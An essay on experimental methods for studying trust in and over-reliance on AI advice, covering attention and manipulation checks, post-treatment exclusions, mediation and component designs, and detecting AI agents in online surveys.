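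Researchers often let participants retake a check they failed, which reduces the number of failures. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gave participants two attempts at a comprehension check after the tutorial and excluded 12 people who failed both. Such exclusions are harmless if everyone gets the same tutorial and questions before being assigned to a group. If each group's tutorial covers its own interface, the group with the harder interface may lose more people.

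### Checking whether people believed the treatment

In other experiments, the treatment is what participants believe about the AI, such as whether their partner is an AI or a person. In *A funny companion* (2025), a study of brain responses to humour, the researchers told participants that their jokes came from either a chatbot or another person, but an experimenter controlled the jokes through a computer program. Afterwards, 63 people named the partner they had been told they had. The researchers excluded one person in the human condition who answered "a PC", although the program's role arguably made this the most accurate answer.

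Excluding one participant is unlikely to matter much there, but excluding many because they didn't believe the cover story is worrying. People who see through a cover story may be unusually attentive or suspicious, and we would expect such people to be better at catching an AI's errors. Some cover stories are also harder to believe than others, so excluding people who disbelieve them can remove many more participants from one condition than from another.

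When a belief check shows no difference between conditions, the treatment may have failed or the check may have been poor. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports a priming experiment with 46 people in which the planned check, based on open-ended first impressions, showed no difference (p = .75). Many participants had said they couldn't yet judge the AI. The researchers then turned to other checks at the end of the study. On one, people primed to see the AI as having a mind described it that way somewhat more often (p = .07). Answers at the end may reflect the whole conversation as well as the prime, and researchers who try several checks are more likely to get a favorable result by chance.

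### Regrouping people by what they came to believe

Instead of dropping people who did not believe what they were told, researchers sometimes move them to the group that matches their belief. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) compared participants both by the group they were randomly assigned to and by what they believed. According to the MIT News article *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was either caring, manipulative or without motives. Half of each group then talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

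After the conversation, participants said what they thought the chatbot's motives were and rated how trustworthy it was. Of those told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Dropping the people who disagreed would remove 12% of the caring group and 56% of the manipulative group. The table gives average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. The p-values also include the group told that the chatbot had no motives.

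| Chatbot | How people are grouped | Caring | Manipulative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | What the researchers told them | 5.13 | 3.81 | .0005 |
| GPT-3 | What they believed afterwards | 5.17 | 2.38 | < .0001 |
| ELIZA | What the researchers told them | 1.83 | 2.02 | .78 |
| ELIZA | What they believed afterwards | 3.13 | 1.35 | .003 |

For GPT-3, the randomised comparison supports the claim that describing a chatbot as caring or manipulative changes how much people trust it. Regrouping the participants more than doubles the difference in trust, from 1.3 points to 2.8. For ELIZA, there is no sign in the randomised comparison that the descriptions changed trust, but regrouping produces a large and significant difference.

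The regrouped comparison shows only that people who thought the chatbot was caring also tended to find it trustworthy. They answered both questions after the conversation, so someone who enjoyed it could have answered both favourably. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the results for "those who perceived a caring motive". To see what the priming statements did, a reader needs the rows that group people by what the researchers told them.

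### Simulated AI and suspicious participants

Belief checks are common partly because many experiments use a simulated AI. Researchers write the advice in advance or have a person produce it, while participants think they are dealing with a working system. In the "Wizard of Oz" version, someone secretly operates the system. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a research assistant triggered recorded messages in a robotic voice while participants made moral decisions. The researchers told participants afterwards that the AI was simulated.

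Simulating the AI lets researchers control how often it is wrong and on which cases. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 study of overreliance by Buçinca and colleagues, in which a simulated AI recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in 75% of meals. The researchers explained that they had not trained a real model because they wanted to control its errors. A real model might make too few errors for a study of wrong advice, or make them only on unusual cases.

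Some researchers use a real model but misdescribe it. Collins discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that an AI was 85% accurate. This was true of the practice cases, which had been selected to match that figure. In the main task the advice was 58.3% accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed some of the predictions. Collins objects that participants had good reason to rely on the AI after what they had seen, so their reliance is hard to interpret as a bias.

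Experimental economists have a strong norm against deception, partly because participants who expect it behave differently. Many people on platforms such as Mechanical Turk take part in many studies, and each debriefing can make them more suspicious of the next study. Collins acknowledges not knowing how large this effect is. If it is large, more participants will fail belief checks over time, and excluding them will leave a less and less typical group.

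A warning could also affect whether people believe the AI is real. It might make a simulated system more convincing, because real chatbots carry similar warnings, or it might make people wonder whether the study is about catching errors. Either way, belief is a post-treatment variable, so dropping the doubters would undo part of the random assignment.

In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, people played the part of the AI. Participants divided points in groups of three, and the screen labelled each opponent Human or AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. The analysis covers 2,234 participants after exclusions. Godazgar and colleagues report the number of people lost from the study only for all conditions combined, and acknowledge that losses may have differed by label. Separate counts for each label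 would let readers judge whether those losses could explain part of the gap.

### Automated survey respondents

Some survey participants may now also be AI agents. An agent could make a warning look weaker by ignoring it, or stronger by following it more consistently than people do. Either way, its answers are not evidence about human oversight, so researchers have good reason to exclude suspicious responses more often than before.

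Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agent set-ups each complete a survey 40 times. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. Google's reCAPTCHA, which estimates whether a visitor is human, flagged two agents every time and never flagged three. A record of attempts to paste text caught two others on every run. A question about a visual illusion, designed to fool AI models, caught no agent more than 43% of the time. Open-ended answers were the best way to tell agents from people.

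Three of these agents ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of the electricity, and another cost about 4 cents per survey. Rilla and colleagues cite estimates that agents are still rare on most survey platforms, but they argue that falling costs make those estimates a poor guide to the future. They tested the agents in January and February 2026, with models such as GPT-4o that were already well behind the best available, so newer agents may be harder to catch.

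Ordinary attention checks may be especially unhelpful for screening out AI agents. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) shows that the structure of common survey pages can give agents clues to the correct answer, so they can pass without understanding the question. Excluding participants who fail would remove a tired person who misread a factual question but keep an agent that answered every one correctly, which could increase the share of agents in the sample.

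Many participants use AI for only part of a survey, such as writing a long answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed than others, and that fully automated agents often identified themselves as AI or refused to continue. The paper recommends telling participants not to use AI, asking whether they did, tracking keystrokes and adding open-ended attention checks.

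Researchers can apply many of these safeguards before random assignment. They can check identities when people sign up, and ask for a short written answer before anyone sees a warning. Evidence from later in the survey is harder to use safely, because the treatment may affect it. A participant who sees "Remember to verify this information" might paste the question into another chatbot, and a paste detector would then flag them for following the warning. If researchers exclude people on such evidence, they should report how many they excluded from each arm and also give the result with everyone included.

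### What to do instead

The main analysis should include everyone assigned to a condition. It estimates the warning's total effect, which depends partly on how many people ignore it. That effect may still be a poor guide for a workplace where people pay more attention than an online sample does. Researchers can address this by recruiting participants more like the eventual users, or by measuring attention before assigning anyone.

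Kane and colleagues propose a "mock vignette", a short passage similar in style to the experiment's materials. Everyone reads the same passage and answers factual questions about it before random assignment, so researchers can fairly estimate the effect among people who answered well. When Kane and colleagues repeated several published experiments this way, effects were consistently stronger among those people. A study of AI advice could first show everyone a practice case with advice from the same system, then ask what the system recommended.

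Early questions may make people more careful. Kane and colleagues tested this by leaving out the mock vignette for a random part of some samples, and they found no sign that including it changed the treatment effects. But their experiments measured political opinions. The risk may be greater when the outcome is how carefully people check advice, so a study of warnings should repeat the test.

A single check is also an unreliable measure of attention. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed a survey with four attention checks. Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each one, but the correlations between the checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so many people who passed one failed another. Even when a check comes before treatment, the people who pass include some lucky guessers and exclude some attentive people who slipped up. Comparing treatment groups among those who pass is then fair, but the result may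 differ from the effect on attentive people.

Researchers who planned to exclude participants based on a post-treatment check can still change that plan. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *Excluding participants who failed the attention check*, had registered a plan to repeat their analyses of misinformation corrections without anyone who failed their attention checks, one given before the treatment and one after. They excluded only people who failed the first, explaining that selecting by a post-treatment variable is not recommended. The estimated effects were similar to those for the full sample.

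If a check has to come after treatment, researchers should still collect the outcomes of people who fail it and publish the pass rate for each arm. Aronow and colleagues couldn't calculate bounds for the original nuclear weapons experiment because they had no record of how many people it had dropped. With the pass rates and everyone's outcomes, readers can calculate the total effect and the bounds. The bounds will often be too wide to be useful, but readers will then know that a precise estimate for always-passers depends on further assumptions.

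Nakamura and Imai offer a way to get a precise estimate from three imperfect checks. They assume that the checks make unrelated errors, so that among treated people with the same engagement and background, passing one check does not help predict passing another. Researchers can then use the pattern of agreement between the checks to work out how accurate each one is and how many people were engaged. With further assumptions, including that the treatment has no average effect on people who would not take it in, this gives the effect among engaged people, even when the checks come after treatment.

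The first of these assumptions could fail if the questions are too alike, or if some people read the warning but struggle with the language of all three questions. The second resembles the exclusion restriction but is weaker, because it concerns only people who did not take in the treatment, rather than everyone who failed a quiz. In the survey with four attention checks, which was about whether to allow a Ku Klux Klan rally, the method estimated a larger effect among attentive people than was found in the full sample or among the people who passed. Researchers could usefully add the method to a warning experiment if they design the three checks in advance and also report the total effect.

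Researchers can use a separate pilot to test whether people notice and understand a warning, so that the answers cannot distort the main result. They can randomly assign the warning within a small sample, ask the manipulation check straight away, and revise the wording or position until most people pass. Questions about whether a simulated AI seems real also belong in the pilot. Aronow and colleagues caution that the people in a pilot may differ from those in the final study, so researchers should recruit both in the same way. Researchers can still ask the check at the end of the main experiment, as long as they don't use the answers to decide whose data to keep.

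## Designs that manipulate the mediator itself

Regression-based mediation goes wrong because people's trust differs for reasons the researchers did not control. If researchers could assign each person's level of trust by coin toss, people who like technology would be spread evenly across the high-trust and low-trust groups. Any difference in reliance between the groups would then come from trust or chance. In the example where 83% of the warning's effect appeared to pass through trust, both groups would rely on the AI equally, so trust would no longer appear to mediate the effect.

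Researchers can't set a person's trust directly, so they have to change something it depends on. For an AI system, the obvious choice is its track record. One group might see the AI get nine of ten practice cases right while another sees it get only five right, or the groups might read that it was right in 90% or 50% of earlier cases. Everyone should then see the same advice in the main task, with the same errors, so that the groups differ only in the AI's history. Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's accuracy in the main task itself, so their groups received different advice as well as different reasons to trust it.

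Bullock, Green and Ha's 2010 paper, which set out the bias in mediation regressions, also gave three reasons why randomising the mediator may not be enough. The manipulation may change other mediators too. It reveals the mediator's effect only in people whose mediator it changes. And when effects differ between people, multiplying the treatment's average effect on the mediator by the mediator's average effect on the outcome does not give the average indirect effect.

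### Two experiments in a chain

The simplest design uses two experiments. One randomises the warning and measures how far trust falls. The other randomises the track record and measures how reliance changes with trust. The researchers then multiply the two effects. Psychologists call this double randomisation. Angela Pirlott and David MacKinnon reviewed it and other designs in 2016.

Let a be the number of points by which the warning lowers a person's trust, and b the number of points by which their reliance falls for each point of trust they lose. Suppose half of the participants are new to AI. The warning lowers their trust by 2 points, but they rely on the AI's advice as much as before because they know too little about the task to manage without it. The other half use AI every day and already know that it makes mistakes, so the warning leaves their trust unchanged, although they would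 rely on AI less if they trusted it less.

| Participants | a | b | Indirect effect (ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to AI | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Daily users | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both experiments give correct answers, an average a of 1 and an average b of 1. Their product is 1, but the warning's indirect effect is zero for every participant. If a and b were both 2 in one half and both 0 in the other, the experiments would find the same two averages, and the true average indirect effect would be 2. In general,

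average of ab = average a × average b + covariance of a and b

and neither experiment reveals the covariance, because nobody can observe a single person's a or b.

Multiplying is safe if trust affects everyone's reliance equally, but Wunsch and Strobl (2018), in *Identification of Causal Mechanisms Based on Between-Subject Double Randomization Designs*, show that a weaker assumption can be enough. If the mediator's effect varies only with characteristics that the researchers have measured, they can estimate b separately for each group of people and give more weight to the groups whose mediator the treatment changes. In the example above, researchers who had asked about experience with AI would put all the weight on the newcomers, whose b is zero, and correctly estimate an indirect effect of zero.

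Wunsch and Strobl tried this on data from a laboratory experiment in Kenya, where participants decided how much money to give a partner who had lost income. Some participants had chosen between a safe and a risky project, while others had been assigned one at random. The treatment was having a choice, and the mediator was the riskiness of the project. Because the researchers had also asked everyone which project they preferred, they knew what the people without a choice would have chosen and could calculate the indirect effect without further assumptions. They rejected the assumption that risk affected everyone's giving equally. When they let the effect vary with measured characteristics, they reproduced the correct result, even after leaving out the main reason people chose different projects.

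This is good evidence for the method, but the benchmark relies on people being able to say which project they would choose. Trust experiments have no such benchmark, because people cannot reliably say how much they would have trusted an AI if they had not seen a warning.

### The parallel design

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, worked out what four designs can establish about an indirect effect. In the parallel design, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two experiments, one that randomises only the warning and another that randomises both the warning and trust.

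Suppose that in the first experiment 60% of unwarned people and 35% of warned people accept a piece of wrong advice, so the warning's total effect is to reduce acceptance by 25 percentage points. Suppose also that a track record could set everyone's trust to high or low, and acceptance in the second experiment is as follows:

| | Trust set high | Trust set low |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 46% |
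| Warning | 51% | 31% |

The warning lowers acceptance by 15 points when trust is held fixed, whether high or low. This is the direct effect, so the other 10 of the 25 points must have passed through trust. Because the researchers subtract the direct effect from the total instead of multiplying two effects, they would also get the right answer for the newcomers and daily users.

The subtraction depends on two assumptions. The first, which Imai and colleagues call consistency, is that a given level of trust leads to the same behaviour whether people arrived at it by themselves or the researchers produced it. The second, called no interaction, is that the warning's direct effect on each person is the same at every level of trust.

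For a single yes-or-no decision, the second assumption is hard to believe. Someone might reject advice if they either distrust the AI or see a warning. The warning then changes their decision only when their trust is high, because they would reject the advice anyway when it is low. The four cells of the table can reveal an average interaction, but opposite interactions in different people can cancel out. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which they cancel exactly, and the subtraction gives an indirect effect of zero although the true effect is 100 percentage points.

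Interactions also occur in real data. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region while people decided whether to accept fair or unfair offers of money. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was active, which makes consistency fairly plausible. But the disruption affected responses to unfair offers more than to fair ones. Wunsch and Strobl also found strong signs of an interaction in Kenya. When there is an interaction, the parallel design can only give a range for the indirect effect.

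### Encouraging trust instead of setting it

A track record will not give everyone the same level of trust. In the discussion printed with the 2013 paper, David Kenny wrote that researchers almost never have a pure manipulation of a mediator, and that nearly every manipulation is really an encouragement. The parallel encouragement design allows for this. Researchers randomise the warning and also whether participants are encouraged to trust the AI more, encouraged to trust it less, or given no encouragement. They then measure trust and reliance. For the warning experiment, the encouragements could be a good track record and a poor one.

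The encouragement must affect reliance only through trust, and it must not move anyone's trust in the direction opposite to the one intended. A suspicious participant who reads a very favorable record might trust the system less, which would violate the second condition. Imai and colleagues see the same risk in a common way of making people anxious. Participants write about a frightening memory, but writing about a fear can also relieve it.

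Even if both conditions hold, the design only bounds the indirect effect. The bounds are most informative for compliers, people who have high trust after the favourable encouragement and low trust after the unfavourable one. Imai and colleagues compared the designs on a simulated population that matched the results of the immigration experiment, in which a negative news story raised both anxiety and opposition to immigration. The table shows how precisely each design could determine the indirect effect through anxiety, with the negative story present, given an unlimited sample.

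| Design | Possible indirect effect (percentage points) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the story only | −18 to +83 | 30 |
| Parallel | +9 to +69 | 30 |
| Parallel encouragement, everyone | +3 to +72 | 30 |
| Parallel encouragement, compliers only | +9 to +69 | 39 |

Manipulating anxiety shows that the indirect effect is positive, which the ordinary experiment cannot show, but the ranges are still at least 60 points wide. Imai and colleagues also calculated the indirect effect with the negative story absent. Its true value was slightly below zero, and none of the designs could determine its sign.

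The second limit that Bullock, Green and Ha described is that these experiments estimate effects only for compliers, the people whose trust changes in response to the manipulation. Suppose that a good track record, compared with a poor one, raises the share of people with high trust by 40 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 8 points. If the record affects acceptance only through trust, dividing 8 by 0.4 gives an effect of 20 points among the people whose trust it raised. People who accept whatever the AI recommends may not change their opinion of it after ten practice cases, so the experiment provides little information about them, even though they may be the people an oversight intervention most needs to reach.

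The warning may also change trust among different people than the track record does. It might mainly affect people who had never considered that the AI could be wrong, and the 20-point figure may not apply to them. Carlo Berzuini added in the discussion that being a complier may not be a stable trait, since the same person might respond to an encouragement one time and ignore it another.

### Crossover designs

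In the crossover design, every participant experiences both conditions, with and without the warning, in random order. The researchers measure trust and reliance in the first round. Participants then switch conditions, and the researchers set each person's trust to its first-round level.

Someone who rated their trust at 6 without the warning would then see the warning with their trust still at 6. An ordinary experiment doesn't show how people respond to the warning when their trust stays at its no-warning level. The average indirect effect is acceptance in the first round among people who started with the warning, minus acceptance in the second round among people who started without it.

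The crossover design identifies this effect even when the warning and trust interact. It assumes that setting trust affects reliance only through the level of trust, and that the first round does not affect behaviour in the second. Both assumptions need to hold only on average. Researchers can partly check for carry-over by not manipulating some people's trust in the second round and comparing them with people who faced the same condition in the first.

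In Imai and colleagues' most convincing example, researchers would manipulate documents instead of people. To study discrimination in hiring, they could take real résumés from Black applicants and send them to some employers unchanged and to others with a white-sounding name. The qualifications stay the same, and no employer sees both versions.

A warning is much harder to study in this way. People who start with the warning cannot forget it, so their first round would probably influence their second. The calculation does not use that second round, so researchers could leave it out. But people who start without the warning may still learn from the first round how the AI goes wrong. The researchers would also need a track record that exactly offsets the trust each person loses when the warning appears. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2024), in *When psychological states are mediators*, point out that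 some psychological processes are nearly instantaneous. Even if the researchers restored someone's trust to 6, it might not stay there after the next odd piece of advice.

The crossover encouragement design requires less control. Participants again switch conditions after the first round, but the researchers merely encourage a random group to return to their earlier level of trust. For example, someone whose trust was high without the warning might read about the AI's successes when the warning appears, and someone whose trust was low might read about its failures. If trust and acceptance each have two values, the design identifies the average indirect effect for "pliable" people, those whose trust returns to its earlier level only if they are encouraged. The researchers must assume that the encouragement works only through trust, that nothing carries over from the first round to the second,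 and that nobody returns to their earlier level only when not encouraged.

A longer gap between rounds would make carry-over less likely. A survey experiment on immigration that Imai and colleagues use as an illustration left about two weeks between rounds and found little carry-over. The design also requires a trust rating in each round, and being asked about trust might change how people behave. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives some reassurance on this point. Over-reliance was 34.8% among users who had to report their trust and 37.2% among those who did not, and under-reliance was 40.7% and 42.0%, respectively.

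### Blocking the change in trust

Researchers can also try to stop the mediator from changing and see whether the treatment still works. *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* illustrates this blockage design with a therapy meant to reduce anxiety by changing unhelpful thoughts. If blocking the change in thinking stops the therapy from working, that is evidence for the mechanism. In an enhancement design, researchers amplify the mediator instead and expect a larger effect. MacKinnon noted in the discussion of the 2013 paper that the parallel and encouragement designs correspond to blockage and enhancement designs.

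Researchers could randomise whether participants see the warning and whether they also read that independent testers have just confirmed the system's high accuracy. Suppose the warning lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 25 points without this reassurance and by 5 points with it. The reassurance may have weakened the warning's effect by keeping trust from falling. But the warning may instead work by making people check the advice, and the reassurance could then produce the same results by making checking seem pointless.

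*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a gentler attempt to limit trust's influence on reliance. The researchers wanted to attribute differences in reliance mainly to how a display presented the AI's choices, so they avoided describing the AI in human terms, called its output "suggestions", and gave no feedback or information about its accuracy. Because what participants were told about the AI was the same for everyone, it could not have caused differences between displays. But a more impressive display could still have raised trust and changed reliance that way.

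### Can a track record change trust and nothing else?

All these designs require a manipulation that affects reliance only through trust. A track record that participants experience first-hand is unlikely to meet this condition. Participants who see the AI fail in five of ten practice cases also get practice at spotting its errors, may become more confident in their own judgement, and may start to check more. This is an example of the first limit that Bullock, Green and Ha list, which is that the manipulation may affect other mediators. A written track record doesn't give participants practice at spotting errors, but it can still prompt them to check.

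There is a more basic problem with both kinds of record. They give people good reason to change their beliefs about the AI's accuracy, and those beliefs can change reliance whatever people feel about the system. Suppose a participant starts with no idea how accurate the AI is and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By the usual rule for updating such a belief, the participant should expect an accuracy of 10/12, or 83%, after seeing nine right answers in ten, and 6/12, or 50%, after seeing five. The AI then disagrees with the participant on a question with two possible answers, and the participant is 65% sure of their own. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's, the probability that the AI is right after the good record is

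(10/12 × 0.35) / (10/12 × 0.35 + 2/12 × 0.65) ≈ 73%

After the poor record it is 35%. Even someone with no feelings about the AI should therefore switch to its answer after the good record and keep their own after the poor one. If the good record raised both trust scores and reliance, a researcher could not tell whether trust had contributed to the increase in reliance.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what trust means. *Trust and Time Preference* (Nasvytis, 2022) treats trust as fundamentally a belief about future outcomes. On that definition, a track record changes exactly what the researcher wants to change. "The warning worked by lowering trust" would then mean that people came to expect more errors, and a designer might do better to tell them the actual error rate. If trust is instead an attitude that goes beyond expected accuracy, such as a feeling that the system is on the user's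 side, the same finding would be a reason to change the system's tone. Manipulating the track record cannot distinguish these explanations, although they lead to different designs.

### Experiments that have tried to randomise trust

Nasvytis manipulated trust between people by randomly assigning 102 participants to play 11 rounds of a standard game with either a generous, trusting partner or a mean, suspicious one. In the game, one player decides how much of $10 to send to another, the amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. The partner was really a computer following strategies from earlier human players. The experiment changed short-term trust, but it found no significant effect on patience or on people's certainty about the future, the outcomes that trust was supposed to influence.

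Even a clear effect on patience would have been hard to interpret. Participants' chances of winning a cash prize depended on their total earnings in the game, and a generous partner probably raised those earnings. They might have become more patient because they felt lucky or expected to have more money. An AI's practice record has a similar side effect if participants earn a bonus for correct answers, because a better AI will earn them more.

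Nasvytis also discusses an experiment in which Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to change trust without providing a new track record. They asked people to list either two or ten occasions when trust in their community had been justified. A study of AI could similarly ask for occasions when a chatbot had been right. But people who struggle to think of ten may conclude that the chatbot is not very reliable, so the task can also change beliefs about accuracy. A drug might avoid this problem. One well-known experiment found that the hormone oxytocin increased trust in the same money game, but later researchers disputed the finding because of problems replicating it.

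Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn changed people's trust in a GPT-3 chatbot by describing it as caring or manipulative, without showing them any record of its right and wrong answers. But people have good reason to expect worse advice from a manipulative chatbot, so describing its motives also gives them some information about its accuracy.

The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues came closer to separating the assistant's appeal from the quality of its arguments. The assistant used the same prewritten arguments in every condition, with or without warmth and personal explanations, and the researchers designed the dispute so that neither the assistant nor the experts had the correct answer. But neither feature detectably changed trust, so the experiment could not show what a change in trust would do. Each feature on its own still weakened the assistant's influence, apparently by some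 route other than trust, so a friendly tone may also be a poor way to encourage trust.

A better way to manipulate trust might be to tell everyone the AI's true accuracy and then randomise its tone or what people read about its developers' motives. Before the main task, participants would rate their trust and predict how many of the next ten answers would be right, and they would be paid a little for accurate predictions. If the groups differed in trust but made similar predictions, the manipulation would have changed something besides the accuracy people expected. Predictions could still rise in some people and fall in others without changing the group average, and tone could affect reliance by distracting people or making them want to please the assistant. But a difference in reliance would be much better evidence about trust as an attitude than a difference found after showing people different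 track records.

Researchers could also compare several manipulations with different side effects. Donald Rubin explains in his comment on Imai and colleagues' paper that a mediator's effect is well defined only if the outcome is the same however researchers produce a given change in the mediator. If a written record, a change of tone and a list of remembered successes each raise trust by one point, they should raise reliance by about the same amount in similar people. Different results would show that at least one manipulation works through something else, or that "trust" covers several attitudes with different effects. Similar results would support trust as the cause, because otherwise each manipulation's side effects would have to produce the same change by coincidence.

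In the same discussion, Bullock and Green doubted that any experimental design would let social scientists estimate indirect effects convincingly. They recommended studying how a treatment affects the mediator and how changing the mediator affects the outcome, without trying to combine the two. Imai and colleagues replied that very few studies in the social and medical sciences would remain valid if researchers had to avoid every untestable assumption. They also argued that bounds and sensitivity analysis can still be informative.

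Bullock and Green's more modest aim is easier to defend for trust in AI. Randomly assigning a track record identifies the record's total effect on over-reliance, which helps someone decide whether to show users the system's past errors. Attributing that effect to trust requires assuming that the record changed nothing else, and the two-option question example shows how easily that assumption can be false. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends varying parts of the intervention instead, so researchers do not have to set trust at all.

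## Designs that add, remove or hold fixed parts of an intervention

A warning beside AI advice both informs people that the system makes mistakes and interrupts them just as they are about to accept an answer. To find out which of these reduces over-reliance, researchers can write a second message that interrupts people without mentioning mistakes, and randomly assign who sees which message. If both messages reduce over-reliance equally, the interruption probably causes the reduction.

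Researchers can add or remove features of an intervention so that each version engages some possible mediators and not others. They then compare outcomes between randomly assigned groups, without having to measure a mediator. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* calls this approach implicit mediation analysis, and *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) describes the result as qualitative insight into the mechanism. To estimate the exact size of the effect through trust, researchers still need the stronger assumptions of ordinary mediation analysis.

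### Taking an intervention apart

Freire's university course on experimental methods, *DATASCI 385*, illustrates the approach with an experiment by Gerber, Green and Larimer. They sent households one of four postcards before an election. Each postcard after the first contained everything in the previous one and added something new.

| Postcard | Turnout | Added by the new part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
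| Reminder of civic duty | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| The same, plus a note that researchers are studying turnout | 32.2% | 0.7 points |
| The same, plus the household's own voting record | 34.5% | 2.3 points |
| The same, plus the neighbours' voting records | 37.8% | 3.3 points |

Random assignment protects each of these comparisons from confounding. Revealing the neighbours' records got more people to vote, and the experiment showed this without a questionnaire about social pressure. It doesn't show whether people voted out of shame, pride or fear of gossip. Someone choosing which postcard to send doesn't need to know that, but it might matter to someone designing a different way to apply social pressure.

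Because the parts came in a fixed order, the table also doesn't show what the neighbours' records would do alone. *Mechanisms*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, makes the same point about a water-saving experiment with about 100,000 households near Atlanta. Tips alone had no effect. Tips with a moral appeal reduced water use for a year, and adding a comparison with other households made the reduction last at least three years. Perhaps the comparison would have worked without the tips and the appeal, but no group received it alone. A full factorial design would have answered that question by testing every combination of the three parts, which requires eight groups.

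### When one part engages two mechanisms

A component experiment reveals a mechanism only if the researchers are right about what each component does. In a drug trial, for example, a placebo gives patients the experience of taking a pill without the active ingredient. If patients in both groups have the same expectations, any difference between the groups must come from the drug's chemistry. But *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) points out that side effects can lead patients to suspect that they have the real drug, in which case expectations differ between the groups.

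The placebo for a warning would be a neutral message of the same size, colour and position, such as "The AI's advice appears below". Comparing it with the real warning isolates the effect of the words, but the words may themselves do several things. "Remember to verify this information" both prompts people to check the advice and suggests that the advice is unreliable, and no edit to the sentence would clearly remove one effect and keep the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* raises a similar doubt about a job-search workshop that targeted several psychological processes, because it is hard to imagine dividing such a workshop into elements that each affect only one of them.

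Researchers can also vary how strong a component is. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* proposes giving groups different intensities of a treatment to change the mediator by different amounts. For example, a warning could have mild, moderate and severe wordings. If only the severe wording lowered trust but all three reduced over-reliance equally, lower trust would be a poor explanation for the reduction. If trust and over-reliance instead fell together as the wording became more severe, the result would be less conclusive, because a more severe warning probably also makes people check the AI's output more.

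### Holding a belief fixed

Suppose researchers suspect that a warning works by making people expect more errors. They can keep the warning the same and tell everyone the AI's error rate, so that people learn little more about it from the warning. They need four groups. The invented figures below show how many people in each group accept a piece of wrong advice.

| | Error rate not stated | Everyone told that 10% of the AI's answers are wrong |
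|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | 55% |
| Warning | 40% | 52% |
| Effect of the warning | 10 points fewer | 3 points fewer |

Political scientists call the difference between the two effects the eliminated effect:

eliminated effect = total effect − effect with the fact held fixed = 10 − 3 = 7 points

Most of the warning's effect disappears when everyone knows the error rate, so beliefs about the error rate play some part in how the warning works. But two quite different processes could produce these numbers.

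In the first, the warning lowers acceptance by 7 points by making people expect more errors, and by another 3 points whatever they expect. Telling everyone the true error rate removes the 7-point drop, which in this case is an indirect effect.

In the second case, everyone already thinks the AI is wrong 30% of the time, so the warning doesn't change anyone's estimate. It encourages people to act on the doubts they already have, which lowers acceptance by 10 points among people who expect 30% errors but by only 3 points among people who expect 10%. The 7-point difference is now entirely an interaction, and the indirect effect is zero.

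Data from the four groups cannot distinguish these explanations. The parallel design gets an indirect effect from the same kind of data by assuming no interaction. Without that assumption, the answer is less detailed but easier to defend. It can still be useful, since both explanations imply that a warning will have less effect on users who know the system rarely fails.

Researchers also choose what to call the "mediator" here. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) makes this point about experiments that randomise many features of a description at once. The design treats all the features alike, and researchers choose which one to call the treatment based on their interests. In the table, stating the error rate raises acceptance by 5 points without the warning and by 12 points with it. The gap is again 7 points because both calculations measure the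 same interaction between two randomised messages.

Interpreting the result in terms of beliefs requires several assumptions, including that stating the error rate affects acceptance only by changing what people believe about that rate. The statement could instead act as a warning itself, in which case the original warning might add little because people had already been warned. The table gives some evidence against this, because acceptance among unwarned people rose from 50% to 55% when they learned the rate, whereas a warning should have lowered it.

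People must also believe the error rate they are told. If only half of them did in the first scenario, the warning would still reduce acceptance by 6.5 points among people told the rate, and the eliminated effect would shrink from 7 points to 3.5. A small eliminated effect may therefore mean that the belief is unimportant or that the message failed to change it. Researchers can find out which by asking people in a separate pilot what they think the error rate is.

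Finally, the result may depend on the error rate people are told. Telling them that 30% of answers are wrong would eliminate nothing in the second scenario, because they already thought so. Ideally, researchers should repeat the experiment with systems that have different error rates, and report each rate.

### Making people think before they see advice

The experiments on AI advice that come closest to this logic mostly compare versions of an interface. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared five. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI misidentified an ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Two versions showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. The other three tried to make people think first. One showed the suggestion only if people clicked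 for it, another required them to give their own answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. Some participants had no AI.

The table shows how often people picked the ingredients correctly, with the three "think first" versions combined.

| | Advice shown at once | Think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person picked the AI's ingredient | 64% | 48% | |
| AI wrong: person picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
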